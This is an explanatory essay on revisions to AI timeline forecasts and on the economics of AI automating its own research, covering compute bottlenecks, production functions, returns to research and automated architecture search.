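|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

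The dates moved later in 2025 mainly because the team found problems in its own model. The version behind *AI 2027* assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much partly automated research would help. With Lifland's median settings, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder (a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder), and the new one gave December 2031. About two years of that five-year difference came from a smaller boost from early automation. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, including the compute needed for experiments added another, and revised estimates of other settings added the rest.

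Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. The boost to AI research was also behind, mostly because the AI 2027 team had lowered its estimate of the initial boost. At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 become 32, so the scenario's takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029.

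In August, with more data, the team put the pace at 70–90%. The average is a rough guide to capabilities because it also includes things like company valuations. Some of the story's political events hadn't happened either. In the story, China merges its AI projects and prioritizes getting compute in mid-2026, but there was no sign that it had done so.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved its forecast dates earlier because coding agents had improved faster than expected. It adopted METR's new set of tasks, added the latest models, and shortened its estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months.

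### The November revision

The largest revision followed METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current extra speed. On those figures, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

Lifland and colleagues were surprised. In August, even the model with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The team's recreation of the *AI 2027* trajectory didn't reach that figure until about April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. By this measure, actual progress had gone from being behind the scenario to being five months ahead of it.

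METR's report was the main reason the team moved its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Its members also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Median or projected date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
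| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date deserves the least trust. The team got it by discarding more than 96% of the model's runs and keeping a few extreme ones, where errors in the settings matter most. The date moves later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May. The team also couldn't establish why its model had been wrong. The simpler extrapolations don't have this problem, but most leave out the further acceleration that automation would cause.

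How far the forecast should move depends on how strong METR's evidence is. Someone who gave the speed-up a 4% chance, and thinks the report is five times as likely to appear if the speed-up is real, should raise that to about 17%. If the report is fifty times as likely, the probability should be 68%. Outsiders can't easily judge which ratio is closer to the truth, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence about AI's role from the public version.

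### Why others expect it later

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Past data are noisy, and when growth is accelerating, a small error in the rate of acceleration changes the forecast date a lot. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the report's findings strong evidence for shorter timelines, because AI is closer to automating research, and approaching it faster, than he had thought.

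Disagreements about when human-level AI will arrive often have little to do with how fast benchmark scores will rise. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

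Recent measurements partly support the sceptics. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer on programming tasks that take little effort to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen work inside AI companies. The same models' horizons can therefore differ 40- to 60-fold depending on the work, but only the gap between METR's tasks and company work affects a forecast that starts from METR's horizons. If that gap stays at two or three times, it delays the forecast date by four to six months at the current pace, which is less than the delay implied by the larger gap Naam found.

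Other reasons for longer timelines involve factors the models leave out. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster on the August update, thinks coding may hit a limit if AI's honesty and judgement improve more slowly than its technical skill. Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to account for unknown problems. Expert surveys give much later dates, but mostly for broader milestones.

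### Planning for the early tail

The August forecasts for an Automated Coder show how differently the two ends of a distribution can behave.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their 90% dates are 40 years apart, but their 10% dates differ by only five months. So people who disagree about almost everything else could still agree on how soon to be ready.

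Turchin argued in 2018 that safety planning should use this early end of the distribution, specifically the date by which dangerous AI has a 5% chance of existing. If safety researchers aim to finish by the median date, there is a 50% chance that AI arrives before they are ready. The 2016 survey of AI researchers implied a chance of about 1.25% a year, which reaches 5% after four years, so his date was around 2021. That year passed without an AI catastrophe, but this is weak evidence against the estimate, since something with a 5% chance usually doesn't happen.

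Turchin thought that acting early could also do harm. He warned that a hurried attempt to ban AI would probably fail and would damage longer-term research on alignment, which means getting AI to do what people want.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a patient research programme has a 70% chance of success if AI arrives late and no chance if it arrives early. An emergency programme has a 30% chance if AI arrives early, but only 40% if it arrives late, because by then it has used up money and political support. If the chance of early arrival is 5%, the patient programme succeeds 66.5% of the time and the emergency programme 39.5%. The emergency programme is better only if the chance of early arrival is above 50%.

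If the emergency programme does less damage to later work, leaving a 65% chance of success with a late arrival, it becomes the better choice once the chance of early arrival reaches 14%. For Turchin's 5% to be the right threshold, the programme could lower the chance of success with a late arrival by only about 1.6 percentage points. The threshold should therefore depend on the measure. Turchin's emergency plan includes a simple summary of safety ideas that developers can use straight away, which would take almost nothing away from later research. It also includes a worldwide surveillance system run with AI. That system would be enormously expensive and hard to undo, so a 5% chance of early arrival is a poor reason to build it.

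Mowshowitz's rule for the present is sensible. A plan fails if it assumes that nothing decisive will happen in 2027, or if it has no fallback should AI take longer. Planners can apply this rule without knowing exactly where the 5% point is, which is useful because the tails are the least reliable part of a forecast. A planner who used Kokotajlo's August settings and ignored anything below 5% would have ignored the acceleration that Kokotajlo's team now thinks has happened.

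## How fast new designs can be tested

Forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development depend on how quickly AI researchers could test their ideas. The argument for rapid testing is that cheap compute shortens each experiment and lets a developer run more at once, while human-level AI can propose experiments, run them and interpret the results. Turchin made the argument about compute in 2018, adding that bigger computers can run some experiments that smaller ones can't.

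An experiment that takes 10²¹ FLOP would run for about 3.6 days on eight H100 chips if each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. With 800 chips, a developer could run 100 such experiments in the same time, or finish one in about 52 minutes if the work divides perfectly.

Finishing each experiment sooner is often more useful than running many at once, because researchers may need one result before they can design the next experiment. A project that needs 50 experiments in a row takes six months if each takes 3.6 days, and less than two days if each takes 52 minutes, however many other projects run alongside it. In practice, an experiment never divides perfectly across chips, because the chips have to exchange results and each training step builds on the one before. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even infinitely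 many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes.

### How many AI researchers the hardware could run

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give a simple formula for the number of copies of an AI researcher that a company could run:

copies = *A* × *K* / *c*.

*K* is the compute available for running models, *c* is the compute one copy needs when the system is first built, and *A* is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since then. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies.

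Here is a rough estimate for OpenAI, which had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. It assumes that:

- OpenAI gives 10% of its chips to AI researchers;
- each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves only 10% of that when generating text;
- the model uses 500 billion parameters for each token, which takes 10¹² FLOP;
- each copy works at 10 tokens a second, about twice as fast as a person reads.

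Each chip then produces 100 tokens a second, enough for 10 copies, so the 170,000 chips run 1.7 million copies. If human-level research needs a model ten times larger, they run only 170,000 copies. If each copy also needs ten times as many tokens to do the same work, the number falls to 17,000. Because the copies can run around the clock, 17,000 of them would work as many hours as about 71,000 people with 40-hour weeks.

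Chips that are running AI researchers can't run experiments at the same time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used the rest. It also quotes OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can grow 100-fold only if it starts at 1% or less, so growth at this rate can't last long.

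### When software is the last obstacle

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg examined the old argument that cheap, brain-scale hardware will soon lead to human-level software. Critics usually attack the step from hardware to software, because having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to program it. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if the critics were right and software lagged behind hardware.

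*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises Shulman and Sandberg's argument that a later arrival of human-level AI would bring a more sudden jump in progress. If hardware is the last obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its developers can afford. They will have little left for extra copies, so the growth of hardware will limit progress at first. If software is the last obstacle, hardware will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once they find them, they can immediately run many copies, or faster ones. Shulman and Sandberg called this surplus of computing power a hardware overhang.

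If performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, the same budget would pay for 54 times as many copies after a ten-year delay.

However, neural networks produce an overhang even when hardware is the last obstacle, because training takes so much more compute than running. Using the rules of thumb for both, a cluster that trains a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens in *T* seconds performs 6*ND*/*T* operations a second. A copy working at *s* tokens a second needs 2*Ns*. The cluster can therefore run

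3*D* / (*T* × *s*)

copies, and the size of the model cancels out. For 30 trillion tokens, a 90-day run and 10 tokens a second, that is about 1.2 million copies. It would still be about 290,000 if the chips were only a quarter as efficient at generating text as at training.

Shulman and Sandberg's reason for expecting software to come late also counts against a sudden jump. Sandberg noted that computers had become a billion times more powerful since 1970 and the number of computer scientists had grown 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suggested that discoveries have to come in sequence, so 10,000 people working for a year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten. If so, a million AI researchers might have to wait for one discovery before they could make the next. They would do much better if they could also think faster and finish each experiment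 sooner.

### Automated search over designs

Engineers have been automating parts of this process for a decade. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le had one network, the controller, write designs for other networks. A program trained each design and measured its accuracy on data kept out of training. Reinforcement learning then made the controller more likely to propose designs like those that scored well.

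"Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning" (Zoph and Le, 2016) used one neural network, the controller, to propose designs for others. In a search for a component of a language model, the controller could try at most 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible designs, or one in four trillion. The designs it found still beat earlier models on a standard test, one of them by almost 3.6 points of perplexity. In a separate search for image classifiers, the best design got 3.65% wrong on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes.

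The search ran on 800 graphics chips. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that it took two weeks, while *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) lists 21 to 28 days. These durations imply a total of 11,200 to 22,400 chip-days. The 2019 study found a design with a 2.82% error rate in under four hours on one chip, at least 67,000 times less chip time, though the chip was newer and faster. Researchers had reduced the computing needed for searches partly by letting candidate designs share trained parameters instead of training each one from scratch.

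But people still decided what each search could vary, and none of these searches produced the transformer, the most important design of the period. People invented it in 2017, and most language models still use it. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), all the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight graphics chips. So having the right idea can matter more than testing thousands of variations on an old one.

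Language models can search much more broadly, because they can rewrite any part of a program. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) combines language models that propose programs with software that scores them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps:

1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that gives any program a score.
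2. The system picks earlier programs and prompts from its database, and language models suggest changes to the code.
3. The system compiles and scores the new programs.
4. The best correct programs go back into the database, which also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't get stuck on one approach.

Whitfill and Wu report that AlphaEvolve's discoveries cut the training time of a language model by 1%. If algorithms improve threefold a year, this equals about three days of ordinary progress. This saves a meaningful amount on an expensive training run, but one such gain hardly changes the pace of AI progress.

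Newer systems automate more of the researcher's job. *MLEvolve* (2026) has separate agents to draft a solution, improve it, fix bugs, review the code and interpret the results. If the search stalls, another agent combines the best attempts into a new starting point. In AlphaEvolve and similar systems, people design the search procedure in advance, while *AgentDiscover* (2026) lets an agent run the search itself and leaves only the scoring to a separate program.

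All these systems need to score each design quickly, so they can test thousands of ways to speed up a piece of code but not thousands of ways to train a frontier model. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause spurts of progress that fade. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to zero, training still needs half as much compute as before.

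### How labour and compute combine

To work out how much a million AI researchers would speed up progress, economists use a production function, a formula for the output that a given mix of inputs yields. The simplest is the Cobb–Douglas function:

speed of algorithmic progress = *K*^*a* × *L*^(1−*a*).

Here *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour, and *a* is the weight on compute. Both inputs start at 1. If they have equal weight (*a* = 0.5) and compute stays fixed, 100 times the labour makes progress 10 times as fast. Based on how AI companies divide their research spending, Ho and Whitfill estimate that *a* is about two thirds. With that weight, 100 times the labour makes progress 4.6 times as fast, and a tenfold speed-up takes 1,000 times the labour.

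With a Cobb–Douglas function, enough labour can always make up for fixed compute. A more general formula, the constant-elasticity function, allows for the possibility that it can't:

speed = [*a* × *K*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. When ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the speed cannot exceed *a*^(1/ρ) × *K*. The table shows how much faster algorithmic progress becomes when only labour increases and *a* is 0.5.

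| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

With 10 times the labour, the values in the top three rows are fairly close. So a company could see AI speed up its research considerably and still not know whether it was about to hit a compute bottleneck.

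The term "labour" also obscures some difficulties. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains in efficiency, which allow more copies, from gains in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. In its model, research needs every kind of task, so extra copies can't make up for tasks AI can't do. Researchers working in parallel also duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their discoveries.

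### Cotra's arithmetic

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses these formulas in reverse. It calculates how much AI must have multiplied the work of researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress, as METR's investigation suggested it roughly had at Anthropic.

Overall progress here means growth in effective compute. If AI speeds up algorithmic progress but not the growth in training compute, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. Let *s* be the share of ordinary progress that comes from algorithms, measured in factors of ten. Algorithms must then improve

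1 + 1/*s*

times as fast. If they normally contribute half the progress, that is 3 times. If they contribute two thirds, it is 2.5 times. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

She then assumes a Cobb–Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute count about equally. Algorithmic progress then speeds up by the square root of the increase in labour, so making it 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Other assumptions give higher numbers.

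| Assumption | Labour needed to double algorithmic speed | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas, equal weights | 4 times | 9 times |
| Cobb–Douglas, two thirds weight on compute | 8 times | 27 times |
| ρ = −0.4, equal weights | 5 times | 22 times |
| ρ = −1, equal weights | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

With Epoch AI's growth rates of threefold a year for algorithms and fivefold for training compute, *s* is about 0.41. Algorithms would then have to improve 3.5 times as fast, which takes 12 times the labour even with equal weights.

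Cotra thinks the multiplier may now be about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. This would be like giving every researcher ten days of work time per calendar day. She stresses that this is very different from having ten times as many employees, who would get in each other's way. These figures come from applying the formula on the assumption that the doubling is real and AI caused it, so they aren't separate evidence that it happened.

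### Evidence for a compute bottleneck

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that a software-only acceleration, with no additional chips, would soon stop for lack of compute. Economists usually measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. Inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. One estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. If the elasticity between labour and compute in AI research were similar, the acceleration would fade before software became even ten times as efficient.

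Epoch AI also points out that, of the software fields it has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in both experiment compute and efficiency, each about 3- to 4-fold a year. You would expect this if experiments drove progress, but developers might also buy more chips for a field because it is advancing quickly. Another argument was that programming tools had already automated much of research without a dramatic acceleration, but the apparent doubling at Anthropic has weakened it.

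Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute is a good substitute for researchers, companies should have used far more compute per employee as a result. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the size of that response.

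Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. But larger models may need larger experiments, so they also ran a version that replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

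The two versions give opposite answers, and the data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies responded to changes in the cost of those experiments. The estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 suggests a very different ratio, perhaps partly because it uses a broader definition of experiments.

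The estimate from the first version isn't robust either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements instead of substitutes. But with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would still allow algorithmic progress to become over 300 times as fast, so a σ slightly below 1 need not limit progress for a long time.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers random compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. Either method would be more informative than the estimates from manufacturing.

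People inside AI companies complain of a shortage of compute. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, AI labs are limited by compute for experiments, not by researchers. This shows that compute is the input they would most like more of today, but not how well a vast supply of labour could replace it.

### Getting more from each experiment

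Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide to how much limited compute would slow AI research. Those estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while automating AI research could change the ratio of labour to compute by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And AI researchers can test ideas on small models, which has no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

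The most useful reply is that AI researchers could waste less compute by designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and making their code run faster. In the constant-elasticity formula, the maximum speed is proportional to *K*, so getting four times as much information from each chip would quadruple that speed. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think the best researchers already get about four times as much from each experiment as typical ones. If AI brought everyone up to that level, the maximum speed for ρ = −0.4 would rise from 5.7 to about 23.

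Better algorithms also let developers run more experiments with the same compute. When a method halves the compute needed for a given ability, a developer can run twice as many experiments at that level of ability. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that these need more compute as the frontier advances. Forethought answers that the largest training runs grew faster than the world's total supply of compute, so far fewer near-frontier experiments could be run each year, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

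Barnett's study supports the case for small experiments. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind each original paper. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Nine needed almost no compute, mainly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be tested without full training runs.

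The compute used for the other innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, half of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do that much computation in about 50 minutes, or over 10,000 times a year. However, papers leave out most failed experiments, and the study covers neither later tests at large scale nor the closed companies' secret methods. If there were 100 failures of the same size for every success, the same chips could produce only about 100 successes a year.

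Choosing experiments well can save even more compute. Suppose a developer has 1,000 ideas. Testing each with 1% of the compute of a frontier training run would use as much compute as ten frontier runs. The developer could instead test all 1,000 at 0.001% of frontier compute, the best 100 at 0.1%, and the best 10 at 1%. This takes 0.21 of a frontier run, almost 98% less.

Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so compute would probably not slow a software-only acceleration much in its early stages. It suggests that the exact value within this range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the formula already gives a threefold difference with 1,000 times the labour. Progress would be much faster in either case, but it would be 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2.

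### Methods that win only at large scale

Testing ideas on small models is risky if the methods that work best at large scale do poorly at small scale. Suppose a new method needs twice as much compute as the old one at 10¹⁶ FLOP, but its relative efficiency triples with every tenfold increase in scale. At 10²⁰ FLOP, it is about 40 times as efficient as the old method. A developer who tested only at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have rejected it.

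*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the efficiency gap between real methods can grow with scale. It compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2017, the gap was about 77-fold. The switch to transformers and the better balance between parameters and data found by Hoffmann and colleagues accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains that the study could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale). The other improvements it tested helped about equally at every scale, but together they gave less than a tenfold gain.

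In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson reaches a similar conclusion from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a study he worked on. Combining three methods that help at any scale made a small model 3.5 times as efficient. Methods that need scale have given gains of 10- to 50-fold or more. One of these is multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory wasn't a major problem, and its value became clear only as models grew. Josephson accepts that developers don't need to run frontier-scale experiments constantly, but points out that their "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. On this view, companies with the most compute will keep finding the best methods.

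Josephson's evidence is limited because his team tested only one small model and relied partly on the literature to decide which methods need scale. Small tests can also identify methods that work better at scale. The transformer, the clearest example, was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in a comparison of models with fewer than 30 million parameters. A small test would have shown that the transformer was better, but would have greatly underestimated its advantage at scale.

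Developers can partly solve the problem by testing each idea at more than one size. In the example with 1,000 ideas, repeating the opening round at a tenth of its scale would add only 10% to the compute used in that round and would show whether an idea's advantage grew with size. For multi-query attention, an engineer could have calculated the memory savings for a large model without training one. Neither approach would identify a method whose advantage appears suddenly at large scale for reasons nobody understands, and no one knows how many of the remaining discoveries are like that.

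## Whether faster research keeps speeding up

Suppose software efficiency (the amount of AI work a developer gets from the same chips) doubles every year until AI takes over the research and cuts the next doubling to six months. Later doublings could take longer and longer, so that progress slows again after a one-time speed-up. They could keep taking six months each, so that growth stays steady at the faster rate. Or each could take less time than the last, so that the growth rate keeps rising.

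Cunningham and colleagues point out that machines able to design better machines might not set off the explosion I. J. Good expected, because improvements may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. They use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth whose rate keeps rising even if the developer gets no more chips or human researchers.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

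The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the total effort doubles efficiency twice, a fourfold gain.

Now hold the hardware fixed and let AI do all the research.

1. Efficiency grows as cumulative effort to the power *r*, so doubling efficiency means multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before.
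2. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so they do research twice as fast.

Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. This is less than 1 only if *r* is above 1. If the first doubling takes six months, the rest go like this:

| *r* | First four doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months | 20 months |
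| 1 | 6, 6, 6 and 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24 and 48 months | 511 years |

With *r* at 2, each interval is about 30% shorter than the last, so infinitely many would add up to only 6/(1 − 0.707), or about 20 months. Efficiency can't become infinite, so progress must hit some limit before then. Ideas still get harder to find, since each doubling of efficiency takes 41% more research than the last, but progress speeds up because the workforce grows by 100% each time.

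This calculation leaves out a lot, including the time it takes to train new models, the need for experiments and any tasks that still require people. It also leaves out growth in the number of chips, which makes the slow cases look too slow. If chips keep multiplying and *r* is below 1, progress settles at a steady rate. Each year, software efficiency is then multiplied by the yearly growth factor for chips raised to the power *r*/(1 − *r*). If chips grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for compute sold, software would improve 2.5-fold a year if *r* is 0.5 and 39-fold a year if *r* is 0.8. If chips grew only 1.5-fold a year, the 39-fold figure would fall to about 5-fold. So software can keep improving at a fast, steady rate even if *r* is below 1, as long as the number of chips keeps growing.

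Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also allow for duplicated work and limited experiment compute. They combine these effects into a number *p* and change the formula to

2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1)).

Under their median assumptions, *p* is 0.3. Each doubling then takes only 10% less time than the last if *r* is 2, and 23% more if *r* is 0.5. So *r* alone determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and *p* affects how sharply it does so.

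### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of results by the growth rate of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applied this method to Stockfish, a free chess program. Stockfish's efficiency had grown 55% a year, while research effort, measured by the number of test games its developers ran each day, had grown 23% a year. That gives an *r* of 2.4.

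They then fitted a fuller equation, which allows for random jumps and for the time growth takes to settle down:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *I*^λ / *A*^β.

Here *A* is efficiency, *I* is current research effort and θ is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort helps at a given time, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and *r* is λ/β. For Stockfish, this gave an *r* of 0.83, which is below 1 and a third of the simple estimate, which was above 1.

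| Field | Data on results | Best estimate of *r* | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 255 measurements, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | Efficiency doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Efficiency doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic solvers | Efficiency doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
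| Linear programming | Efficiency doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| US productivity | Yearly figures, 1948–2014 | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 if research helps at all |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Four of the five software estimates are above 1, but each is based on a single average doubling time and a count of people who published on the subject. Only the interval for logic solvers excludes 1, and those programs have little in common with language models. The chess estimate, which has by far the best data, is below 1, but not significantly so.

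Counting authors also leaves out compute. Vision researchers had far more compute for experiments in 2022 than in 2012. If some of their progress came from the extra compute, 1.44 is too high for a developer whose compute stays fixed.

The low figure for the US economy comes from data in a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which argued that ideas are getting harder to find. American research effort grew about 5% a year from 1948 to 2014, but productivity grew only 1.4% a year. In the simple model, if *r* were 0.25 for AI, each doubling would take eight times as long as the last.

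Erdil and colleagues found this evidence surprisingly weak. Research and productivity both rose so smoothly that 66 yearly changes contain about as much information as three independent ones. The data are even consistent with the number of researchers having no effect on productivity. This is a good reason not to apply the 0.25 to AI, but it doesn't support a high *r* either.

Davidson and Houlden started from the vision estimate and adjusted it for the case in which AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips.

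| Adjustment | Estimate of *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (computer vision) | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after pretraining too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger clusters with easy discoveries still to make | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The answer depends heavily on guesses made partway through this calculation. For the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden multiplied the estimate by 2, a compromise between 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. With the other adjustments unchanged, using 1.7 gives an *r* of 1.0, and using 2.5 gives about 1.5. They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with about a 60% chance that it starts above 1. It's hard to justify much more confidence than that in either direction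 on this evidence.

Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the loop already sustains itself, while people still do much of the work. Raising a model's score by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year, which implies an *r* of 1, so 15% more research effort makes algorithms about 15% more efficient. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive.

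Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the first half of 2026, and by the end of that period its staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spread evenly, that is a 9% productivity gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so the true number is probably lower, although they think it has been rising. The threshold is also uncertain because it relies on the same simple division that was off by a factor of three for chess. If *r* were 2, about 8% per point would be enough, and the loop might already be sustaining itself.

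### How far software can improve

Any acceleration has to stop when software gets close to the best physically possible. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first AI able to automate all AI research will take about 10²⁸ FLOP to train, while a person uses about 10²⁴ to learn over a lifetime. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore cut training compute by a factor of about 10,000.

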